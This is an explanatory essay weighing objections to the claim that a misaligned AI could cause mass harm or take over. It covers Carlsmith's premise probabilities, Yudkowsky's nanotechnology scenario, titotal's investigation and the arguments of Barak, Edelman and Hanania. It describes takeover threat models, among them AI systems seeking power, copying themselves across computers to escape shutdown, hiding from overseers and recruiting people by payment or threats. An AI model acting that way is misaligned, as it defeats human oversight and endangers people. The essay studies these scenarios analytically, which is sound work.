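# If an AI had bad goals, could it cause a catastrophe? The objections and the replies

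## What the objection grants and what it denies

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might one day cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the collapse of a society. People have described several ways this could happen, including terrorists using AI to design weapons. The most discussed involves misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject. The argument for worrying about them has four linked steps.

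1. People build AI systems much more capable than today's.
2. Some of these systems are misaligned.
3. The misaligned systems act on their goals, including by seeking power over people.
4. They succeed, and the result is mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

Critics can reject the argument for AI catastrophe at any step. Some expect the technology to stall, and others expect developers to give their systems acceptable goals. Critics who raise the objection discussed here grant, sometimes only for the sake of argument, that the AI is very capable, has bad goals and is acting on them, but they deny that it could do harm on a mass scale.

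The last link matters even to people who find the middle ones far-fetched. Many people dismiss the whole subject because they find it hard to believe in a rogue AI, one that operates outside human control. Michael Nielsen (2025) replies in *ASI existential risk* that the danger lies in the power such systems would make available, whoever holds it. If he is right, someone who expects every AI to stay obedient still needs to know what a very capable one could physically do, because an obedient AI could serve a doomsday cult.

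*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Governments might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that leave people alone, or people might detect and disable the systems whose goals don't. Only the last story, which the paper calls oversight, looks much like the objection, and it covers only the part about human resistance. The paper's definition of "extremely powerful" absorbs the other parts, because an AI qualifies only if it has the capabilities it would need to threaten humanity's survival. A highly intelligent system that couldn't get past the laboratory work would therefore presumably belong to the first story. When someone predicts "powerful" AI, it helps to check whether they mean intelligent or deadly, since the critics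 who raise this objection deny that an intelligent system is necessarily a deadly one.

### Catastrophe, takeover and extinction

Three outcomes are easy to confuse. Catastrophe has the meaning given above. Extinction is the death of every human being, a far stricter standard. Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not they kill anyone.

Suppose a misaligned AI releases an engineered virus, and a critic answers that no virus reaches everybody, since some people live on remote islands or spend months in submarines. If the virus kills 99% of the roughly eight billion people alive, about 80 million remain and the extinction claim is false. The catastrophe claim is still true, because nearly eight billion people have died. The takeover claim could also be true, since an AI that holds the working power stations, factories and weapons could rule 80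 million people, probably more easily than eight billion. So an argument that some people would survive answers only the extinction claim. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, chose the strict standard of extinction for its study of three ways AI might wipe out humanity. Nielsen also points out that a disaster that spares most people could still lead to extinction, by setting off wars and breakdowns of infrastructure that eventually kill the rest.

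People who expect a takeover disagree about the death toll. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks large fractions of humanity would die but literal extinction is unlikely, and he warns that the topic is very speculative. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because he thinks people would fight back rather than simply die as a side effect of AI-run industry. If Levin is right, the middle case in the virus example, where most people die and some live on under AI rule, is less likely than it looks.

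The term "existential catastrophe" also causes confusion. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) follows the philosopher Toby Ord and uses it for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. A permanent takeover could qualify even if nobody died. It could also happen peacefully, since Carlsmith notes that an AI might gain power mainly by supplying valuable goods and services.

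### Four forms of the objection

A physical bottleneck is a step that thinking cannot speed up much, such as running an experiment, building a factory or mining ore. Critics who stress these bottlenecks expect them to stall an AI's plans. Carlsmith, who is on the worried side, concedes much of this. He writes that some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical trials, and that a plant that makes computer chips costs billions of dollars. Large installations are also hard to hide.

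An AI also depends on people, who make its chips, repair the buildings that house it and operate the grids that power it. An AI that killed its maintenance crews would not outlast them for long unless it was self-sufficient, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra defines as having the machines and industry to maintain and copy itself if every human died. This dependence may shrink. Carlsmith suggests that much more of the world's infrastructure may run automatically by the time such systems exist, and that an AI could also get people to work for it by paying, persuading or threatening them. An AI that still needed workers would have a reason to keep some people alive, but no obvious reason to keep all eight billion alive or to leave them in charge.

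Other critics question how much power intelligence gives. Writers who worry about AI often point out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith objects that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that an AI could far outperform the best individual workers and still fall short of the best human organisations with the best equipment. Those organisations also have tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and do not fully write down. It is unclear how much of it an AI could work out by reasoning alone.

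The remaining form of the objection concerns countermeasures, which are anything people do to detect, contain, disable or survive a harmful AI. Some would be easy, as in Carlsmith's example of a laboratory that notices its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. A system that had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to get rid of. Nielsen calls it unrealistic to think people could simply turn such systems off. He takes more seriously the claim that institutions would respond with police and intelligence work, controls on the equipment for making viruses, and AI on the defenders' side, but he doubts whether they would respond fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues worry instead that even small chances of failure add up over thousands of years. This is a strong argument against a promise of permanent safety,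 but a much weaker one against a forecast for the next few decades.

### Carlsmith's premises, with one number changed

Carlsmith, who wrote his paper at the foundation Open Philanthropy, put a probability on every step of his argument, so we can see how the objection changes the overall probability. His argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These are systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that accurately represent what gaining power would do for those plans. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives the later steps shorter names: misalignment, power-seeking, disempowerment and existential catastrophe.

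Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true, and the deadline for all of them is 2070. The last two columns are calculated by multiplication.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Running product with premise 5 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 52% |
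| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 0.14% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.13% |

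The objection applies to premises 4 and 5, which concern the scale of harm. Carlsmith uses Hurricane Katrina to show how far apart they are. The storm cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, so a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Katrinas, which is far short of the disempowerment of everyone.

If a critic who finds the four forms of the objection persuasive puts premise 5 at 1% and leaves the other premises unchanged, the overall probability drops from about 5% to about 0.13%, or roughly 1 in 780.

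The probability in the row for premise 4 is unchanged, though, so this critic still accepts a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so harm well beyond his threshold could still leave people in charge. His premises include a threshold for damage in dollars and one for disempowerment, but none for deaths, so the table gives no probability for a catastrophe that kills millions without a takeover. A critic who wants to rule out such a catastrophe has to dispute premise 4 too.

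The 1% is also harder to defend than it looks, because it assumes that premise 4 has already come true. In that world, misaligned systems have got past the tests, early warnings and existing countermeasures and done enormous damage, so we should be less confident in human countermeasures than we are today. The argument from physical bottlenecks is less affected, since a trillion dollars of damage does not make a factory any quicker to build.

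Carlsmith is uncertain about all these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% partly with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate premises.

Some readers thought Carlsmith's initial estimate of 5% was too low. Nate Soares called it "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that listing the steps to disaster may bias everyone towards low estimates, and that one could instead list what has to go right for humanity to be safe. Carlsmith had anticipated part of this problem. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends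 to lower the product. He reran the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he doubted that this proved much, because he was used to the six-premise version.

### The burden of proof

Critics and proponents also disagree about who has the burden of proof. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew over 150 million views within days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought that the warning had value but called it vague and without proof. She mostly wanted details about the companies, since Coxon had named no project to shut down and no decision in which leaders ignored a danger. A sceptic about mass harm wants to know instead how a system in a data centre would kill or subdue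 people who are trying to stop it, step by step.

Proponents reply that the lack of a named path to catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, holds that proponents don't need to name one. Carlsmith lists mechanisms, including hacking and biological weapons, but only as illustrations, and he expects any real case to involve factors that are hard to anticipate today.

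How weak the evidence is depends on how good people are at finding such paths. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out thinking it 50% likely that a workable path to mass harm exists, and analysts then look for one and fail. If they would have found an existing path 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 5%. If they would have found it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. Proponents are in effect assuming the low success rate, because the path might depend on abilities that no human analyst has. That is a fair point about a system far beyond human level, but it is much less convincing for one that is only somewhat better than its opponents. Carlsmith himself warns against assuming that an AI will have access to every physically possible form of competence. Another drawback of an unnamed path is that nobody can check it for bottlenecks.

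Nielsen attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how much evidence people need to be convinced. Some want direct proof before they worry, while he and others find simple models and rough scenarios sufficient. He compares this to the early dispute over global warming, in which the scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s.

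Some replies try to shift the burden of proof to the sceptics. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the online post of Carlsmith's paper, pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and found that far too confident. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar argument at greater length. They want sceptics to explain how humanity survives, and they treat their four survival stories as layers of protection that must all fail before AI destroys humanity. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding once the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If that chance is 90%, the risk falls to 0.01%.

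They think a 90% estimate is unreasonable, given the difficulties they raise for every story. But they set aside how exactly an AI would destroy humanity, whether by weapons, a virus or slow economic displacement, which is what the critics are asking about.

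## Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario and the need for experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone needs to name a path to extinction, but he describes one in his essay *AGI Ruin*. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, whose only link to the world is the internet. It designs molecules and orders them from companies that make them for customers. It then pays or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is behind the request to do the small amount of manual work that remains. The result is a crude factory too small to see, which builds better machines. Those machines copy themselves using air and sunlight, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment.

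If the plan worked, most of the objection would fail. The AI would need no large industrial plants, so inspectors would have little to find. It would soon stop needing people, because microscopic machines could do the work of human industry. Countermeasures would be useless, because nobody would learn of the attack until it had succeeded.

Yudkowsky calls this story a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might find something better. He does not predict that an AI would use this particular method. He thinks, more generally, that a sufficiently capable mind with a decent channel to the outside world could gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. Showing that an AI would choose some other weapon therefore doesn't refute him. But if nobody can build the machines, or if an AI would need thirty years of laboratory work to build them,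 then he hasn't established his lower bound and the general claim needs other support.

### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's objections

The idea of such machines comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who described them in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Chemists ordinarily mix molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler wanted to hold reactive molecules in exact positions, so that only the intended reaction could happen. He thought devices that did this, which he called molecular assemblers, could build almost anything, including more of themselves. Part of the attraction was speed. A moving part shrunk by a factor of a million can repeat its motion a million times as often, so a factory made of such parts could produce a million times as much for its weight.

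Richard Smalley, who had won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the letters in which he and Drexler argued about it. Smalley's two famous objections were that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat, because they would be made of atoms and could not all fit around a reaction, and too sticky, because the atoms they carried would bond to them. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, which build molecules inside cells, bring reacting molecules together without gripping every atom, and he proposed to do something similar mechanically.

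Smalley then argued that Drexler's assembler would face a problem whether or not it worked in water. If it worked in water, as enzymes do, it couldn't make materials that are unstable in water, and biology has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler replied that precise positioning would do much of the job that water and enzymes do in cells. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but he thought it would usually be the wrong one, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

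Neither man persuaded the other. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that no scientific case against Drexler's ideas had held up in the dozen years since he set them out rigorously. That counts in Drexler's favour, but it doesn't show that his ideas would work in a laboratory.

The dispute is also less directly relevant to Yudkowsky's scenario than it first appears. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that Smalley's finger objections concern building things by mechanical positioning, not self-replication. And Smalley's dilemma is a much bigger obstacle to manufacturing than to killing people. A machine limited to the materials of living things can't make a laser, but pathogens are made of those same materials and can kill people.

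Drexler's side of the argument doesn't fully support Yudkowsky's scenario either. By 2003 Drexler was describing desktop-sized factories with conveyors and computers inside, and he wrote that they contained no roaming swarms of replicators. Defending these factories doesn't show that a machine could feed and copy itself in the open air, which poses further problems.

### titotal's investigation

Twenty years later, in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023), a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, asked how far anyone had got. "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's name for his machines. He seems to have coined it on Twitter in 2021, and titotal found no scientific paper that used it. But there had been a real attempt to build Drexler's assembler out of diamond-like material.

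The theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle were the main figures in the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s. They planned to place atoms on a diamond surface, then assemble complex structures, run the process many times in parallel and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish everything except the factory by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

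They never completed the opening stage. Nearly everyone involved was a theorist, and as far as titotal could tell, every paper on the project's list was theoretical or computational. One paper simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on diamond and then withdraws. Withdrawing is the hard part, because a tool at this scale can only hold the atoms by bonding to them, and it may take them along when it pulls away. In the simulation, one version of the tool failed four times out of five and another failed every time. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the better tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Two simulations of the same small step gave very different answers, which illustrates why people run experiments.

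Philip Moriarty led the only experimental team, at the University of Nottingham. It spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images of the surface. Without a clear image, researchers can't tell whether they have placed an atom correctly. The team switched to silicon, which is easier to handle, and made a tiny mechanical switch. titotal found almost no mention of the subject in the literature after 2013. The collaboration had less money than it wanted, so its failure is partly evidence of limited effort.

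Moriarty told titotal that science was "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. Researchers at IBM had used a probe to spell out their company's initials with individual atoms 33 years earlier, but nobody had yet used one to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of nanofactory was at least 60 years off, if it was possible at all. Earlier forecasts had been much too early, including Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction that the technology would arrive by 2010.

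The 60-year figure assumes human research at its 2023 pace, so it doesn't establish what an AI could do. titotal's argument about AI starts from the amount of computation that simulation requires. Physicists know the equations that govern chemical bonds but can't solve them exactly for anything complicated, so they use approximations. The computation needed for one standard high-accuracy method grows with the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the number of atoms multiplies the work by 128. Faster methods are less exact, and even with them a high-quality simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. A superintelligence might well invent better approximations, but it would still have to check them against measurements.

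So the AI needs a laboratory, and titotal thinks either way of running one would be slow. If the AI relies on human staff, the work goes at a human pace. To do without them, it has to build a specialised automated laboratory, which itself takes people and probably years. It can't use nanotechnology to speed this up, because nanotechnology is what it is trying to invent.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied under the post that titotal had missed the main question of whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years. He guessed about 50% and admitted that he had made the number up. He gave 5% to a version made of diamond-like material, because he thought some other material would probably be good enough and much easier. titotal guessed that the superintelligences would fail.

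Kokotajlo and titotal both think it at least roughly 95% likely that self-replicating machines more impressive than bacteria are possible in principle. They disagree mainly about the AI's circumstances. In Kokotajlo's scenario, superintelligences have a nation of obedient human workers, and he concedes that working in secret would probably be significantly harder. titotal doubts that so many AIs would cooperate, expects some of the humans to tip off the outside world, and asks why an AI with mind control over people would need nanotechnology at all. Kokotajlo put off answering. His scenario may be more realistic than Yudkowsky's, but it drops the premise that made Yudkowsky's so alarming, that the AI starts with only an internet connection.

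### Why invention takes repeated attempts

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* generalizes the point about laboratories, arguing that most of what an AI would need to learn is specific to nanomachines, so it couldn't pick up the knowledge from unrelated experiments or hide the research inside them. The essay accepts that an AI might eventually build such machines, but claims that the AI's operators could delay this by years if they wanted to, with a little cooperation from the rest of the world.

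Yudkowsky accepts part of this objection. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that making a million failed attempts at nanotechnology is not feasible, so an AI able to build it must be good at applying what it learned elsewhere. He also expects very intelligent systems to need much less evidence than people do, but he acknowledges that one bit of new information can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by their probability.

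Even within this limit, a search can be short. Suppose that one of a billion equally promising designs works. Thirty ideal yes-or-no tests would be enough to find it, because each would rule out half the remaining designs, and halving a billion thirty times leaves about one. But if the only available test is to build a design and see whether it works, each failure eliminates one candidate, and the search takes about half a billion attempts on average. Real research falls between these extremes. A cleverer researcher gets closer to thirty by thinking of tests that eliminate many designs at once, provided that such tests exist and the instruments are good enough to read the results, which is a real constraint because Moriarty's team had trouble seeing the surface it was working on.

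Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has drawn up the most useful list of what holds intelligence back. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks what would still slow it down, and gives five factors:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
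- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so that even enormous computing power lets you predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei thinks these factors would limit an AI heavily at first and less later, as it found new experimental methods or built better instruments. He forecasts that AI could speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold. He rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that extra intelligence would add very little.

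Part of that forecast rests on running experiments in parallel. Thirty laboratories can finish thirty two-week experiments in two weeks if none depends on the others, but if each depends on the result of the one before, the project takes sixty weeks however many laboratories there are. Amodei believes that many of the big discoveries in biology are independent of one another, which would let laboratories pursue them at the same time. Parallel experiments help much less with a single invention that has many stages, and Drexler himself said that nanofactories would require a multistage effort in which each generation of tools builds the next.

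Amodei was writing about medicine developed with an AI that shares human aims, and his list changes when the AI is misaligned. He says that his human constraints assume an AI that doesn't want to break laws or hurt anyone. A misaligned AI could skip clinical trials, and a weapon doesn't have to be safe for patients. But the AI would have to hide, so it couldn't use most of the world's best laboratories, and any equipment order could expose it.

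A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or get around these bottlenecks. Nobody can be, but the objection still holds if the bottlenecks cause a delay of a few years and people notice what is happening and use that time to stop it.

### AlphaFold and bacteria

Yudkowsky's favourite answer to people who call a scientific problem too hard for an AI is the example of protein folding. He says that when he first described his scenario, critics doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without computers the size of planets. An AI system called AlphaFold 2 can now predict the shapes of many proteins accurately on ordinary hardware, and its creators won a Nobel Prize for the work.

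He is right that those critics made a bad argument. They assumed that an AI would have to simulate the physics, but AlphaFold learned from known protein structures instead. Laboratories had spent decades determining more than 100,000 of those structures. No comparable collection exists for diamond-like machines, because nobody has built any. AlphaFold's success therefore weakens titotal's point about how much computation simulation requires, but strengthens the point about the need for experiments.

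Another reply is that bacteria are microscopic and copy themselves. This shows that tiny self-replicating machines are possible, but titotal never denied that. The open question is how far and how quickly a designer could improve on them. Yudkowsky thinks a great deal of improvement is possible. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* is more doubtful, and uses bone as an example. A bone made of better material could be just as strong and weigh less, which would help an animal survive, so natural selection would have favored it. Engineers may still do better, as they have with aircraft, but the example suggests that easy improvements to living things are rarer than Yudkowsky implies.

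### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

Even if titotal is right that this particular plan would fail, Yudkowsky can still reply that a superintelligence would find another. He and Nate Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by comparing humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. The player can't predict the program's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does, but can still be almost certain of losing. In the same way, they argue, we can predict that humanity would lose to a superintelligence without knowing how it would win.

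The comparison works for chess because the two sides start with equal forces and because we have watched chess programs beat people many thousands of times. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers a game in which the sides start unequal. It puts the program AlphaZero at about 3,500 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, and a grandmaster at about 2,500. Under the Elo formula, a player who is 1,000 points ahead should score about 99.7% of the available game points. The essay estimates that AlphaZero's effective strength would fall to about 1,500 if it played without its queen, so the grandmaster would then be 1,000 points ahead and should win almost every game.

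The figure of 1,500 may be too low, since a version of another program, Leela Chess Zero, has learned to play without its queen and has won fast games against strong human players. Even so, the size of the starting disadvantage matters a great deal, and an AI that has no factories or laboratories and must hide from eight billion people starts with a large one. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that the real world has no fixed rules and that a clever opponent might find moves we don't know exist. That is possible, but we can't learn how likely it is from chess, where everybody knows all the legal moves.

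Some reviewers object that the book's case can't be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that it promises evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone but supplies none. They have a stake in the matter, since they say critics accuse their company's work of helping to destroy the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* adds that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. If "superintelligent" means able to achieve almost anything it tries to, then of course a superintelligence would win, but we would then have to ask whether anyone will build one. The definition of "extremely powerful" AI in Cappelen and colleagues' paper has the same problem.

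The charge is fair against the general claim, which only a catastrophe could confirm and no failure by a weaker system can refute. It is less fair against the nanotechnology story, which titotal did manage to check. Even if a check like that goes badly, Yudkowsky could reasonably keep most of his confidence in the general claim. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten independent routes to mass harm and each has a 20% chance of being workable. The chance that at least one works is 89%, and ruling out nanotechnology lowers it only to 87%.

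But the routes may share a weakness. If nanotechnology fails because inventions need long series of experiments, other routes that depend on new inventions are less likely to work too. If the chance of success for each of the remaining nine falls from 20% to 5%, the chance that at least one works drops to 37%. So the reason the scenario fails matters more than the failure itself, and people who propose a new scenario in its place should check whether it has the same problem.

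### What laboratory work could settle

Drexler and Smalley's dispute is the easiest to settle, but only in Drexler's favor. A team could prove Smalley wrong by mechanically positioning molecules to build a complex three-dimensional object. Even if nobody manages this for another twenty years, Drexler's supporters can still say that too few people tried.

Laboratories can also measure how many rounds of experiments an AI needs, which would tell us more about the danger. In 2023 titotal wrote that AI mostly helped with computer code and bureaucratic applications, but that description is now out of date. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson and colleagues had a team of AI agents design 92 small antibody-like proteins against the virus that causes Covid-19. Human scientists made and tested them, and two showed improved binding to recent variants.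 In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to find cheaper ways of making protein outside living cells. It tried about 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost by about 40%. People still prepared the materials and loaded the machines.

These results suggest that an AI need not wait for a human to plan every experiment. The Ginkgo project also ran many experiments in parallel, testing about 6,000 mixtures in an average round. But it took 36,000 attempts to make a known process cheaper, in a field with standard tests and decades of published data. Yudkowsky's AI would have to invent something new in hardly any attempts, in a field with almost no data, while relying on a helper who doesn't know what the work is for. A separate trial with novices in a biology laboratory tested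 whether AI advice can make up for a helper's lack of practical skill.

A better test would give AI systems an unfamiliar engineering problem with little published data and count the rounds of experiments they need to solve it. If successive systems went from fifty rounds to five, the trial-and-error objection would be much weaker. If they stayed near fifty while getting better at everything else, critics would have good evidence that intelligence doesn't substitute for experiments. Yudkowsky could still say that a superintelligence would need fewer rounds than any system in the test, but he would have to explain why the trend would break.

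## Two essays on how much power intelligence gives

An AI that had to invent its weapons would need experiments, but it might not have to invent anything. People with little technology of their own have taken over countries by planning better than their rivals and persuading others to help. An AI that was far better than any human at planning and persuasion might do the same, using existing factories, armies and governments. Two essays argue that it would gain less this way than many people expect. One claims that the world is too unpredictable for superhuman planning to bring much advantage, and the other that people can decide how much power an intelligent system gets.

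### Barak and Edelman's two firms

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to overtake people in many fields, including hacking and at least parts of science. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a system able to carry out strategies that last for years, but they don't think it would defeat humanity.

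They first divide goals into two kinds. A goal is short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a chess game, a piece of software or a bridge design. A goal is long-term if it takes planning over a long time and among many people, and nobody can be confident that the strategy was good until it has played out. Examples include raising a country's income over a generation and taking over the world. A system with short-term goals can still act in the world, for example by driving a car or trading shares.

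The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. People will have AI tools as well. A hostile AI with long-term goals would therefore face people equipped with powerful short-term AI.
2. Extra skill is worth less the further ahead someone has to plan, because distant events are hard for anyone to predict.
3. Most of the value of AI will therefore come from short-term work, which people can get from systems that have no long-term goals.
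4. The hostile AI would be ahead only in long-term strategy, where being cleverer helps least.

Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. Both have excellent engineers, so the firms differ only in their chief executive, and they predict that the AI executive will have little or no advantage. The human executive can ask an adviser to explain a proposal in terms of something measurable, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. The AI executive might have a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess move whose only justification is a huge tree of possible replies. The board would have to follow that strategy blindly for years before finding out whether it worked.

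The essay also argues that long-term planners are harder to train. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a plan, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. It will reach the reward in about 35% of its attempts at a ten-step plan, but in only about one in 38,000 attempts at a hundred-step plan, so it will have almost no successes to learn from. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, when reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. AI companies now use it to train agents that work on computers for hours. But plans that take years are still far longer, and nobody can replay a failed political campaign thousands of times to see what would have worked.

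### How small errors grow

Weather forecasts are the essay's main example of step 2. Forecasters with supercomputers predict the next few days much better than simple rules do. Their advantage shrinks further ahead, until the best forecast is little better than the average for the time of year.

Suppose, for example, that a forecast starts with an error of 1% and the error doubles every week. After six weeks the error is 64%, and after seven the forecast is worthless. A rival whose measurements and models are a thousand times as accurate starts with an error of 0.001%. Ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand, so the rival's forecast lasts ten weeks longer, or seventeen weeks in total. To see a full year ahead, the rival would need to start about 35 trillion times as accurate as the original forecaster.

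Barak and Edelman think economies and countries behave roughly like this, though they don't claim such systems meet the formal definition of chaos. If they are right, a superhuman planner can't work out a ten-year path to world domination in advance.

But an AI may not have to predict far ahead. A planner that can check the situation every week and change course doesn't need a year-long forecast. Suppose an AI competes with people in a long series of small, independent contests and wins 55% of them. It has about an 82% chance of winning most of the first hundred, and about a 99.9% chance of winning most of the first thousand. In this example, a small advantage becomes more valuable over time, even though the AI never looks beyond the next contest.

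So unpredictability is a strong objection to the idea that an AI could take power through an elaborate secret plan, but a much weaker one to the idea that it could do so by exploiting opportunities with a small, reliable edge. An opportunistic AI could still fail, because the contests in a real struggle for power aren't independent. One early mistake could lead its developers to shut it down before it had a chance to recover.

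The essay's evidence about people is weaker than its argument about forecasting. It cites Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, or around the top fifth of the population. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2 standard deviations above average, but the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

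The same figures show that executives of larger companies score higher. The average rises from about 0.4 standard deviations in companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 in medium-sized ones and 0.85 in the largest group. That suggests intelligence helps, at least in getting the job. One reader, in a discussion on the Dwarkesh Podcast site about whether intelligence amounts to power, argued that intelligence can be a strong input to power even if other traits matter too, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The Swedish data cover only the human range, so we can't use them to predict what a mind far outside that range would do with a company.

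### Whether the human executive adds anything

Even if long-range planning gives an AI only a modest edge, people would still have to match the AI in everything else. Barak and Edelman think people could do this with tools. They suggest researchers may be able to extract useful short-term components from a long-term system, and they point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Humanity took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it. Similarly, people might be able to follow and check strategies they could never have devised.

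The essay mentions a less comforting example, chess, in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program could beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero appeared and chess programs became much stronger, presumably because the human partner would no longer add anything. They can reply that winning a chess game is a short-term goal, so their theory predicts that machines will dominate it. But a human executive could become unnecessary for the same reason as the chess partner. If the executive can't tell good advice from bad, insisting on approval for every decision only slows the company down, and accepting all the advice leaves the AI in charge.

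A reader of the essay objected, much as Yudkowsky might, that an AI needs only one superhuman strategy that works, and that arguments about the average value of planning can't rule that out. Barak and Edelman say only that the evidence does not favour the assumptions behind loss-of-control scenarios, and they don't claim to have ruled out such a strategy.

### Hanania and his readers

Richard Hanania, a political commentator with a background in political science, reached a similar conclusion by arguing that societies are hard to predict. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023), he asks how an AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips would get from a computer in Silicon Valley to defeating the Chinese Communist Party. He says his confidence in the argument is pretty low.

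Hanania thinks intelligence stops helping when a problem is either very easy or very hard. Nobody needs to be a genius to understand that five times five is twenty-five. On a very hard problem, such as how to bring democracy to China, someone with an IQ of 120 will probably say more sensible things than someone with an IQ of 80, but he doubts that an IQ of 160 would add much. He suspects that most problems are either very easy or very hard, and that people overestimate intelligence because they focus on the narrow range in between.

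An AI might try to get around this difficulty by simulating the world and practising. Programs mastered chess this way, but that worked because a simulated game of chess is identical to a real one. A simulation of society is only as accurate as the model behind it. The number of relationships to model also grows faster than the number of people. For example, doubling a party from three guests to six raises the number of pairs from three to fifteen. To check its model, the AI would have to test it on real societies, and Hanania argues that this requires the control the AI is trying to gain.

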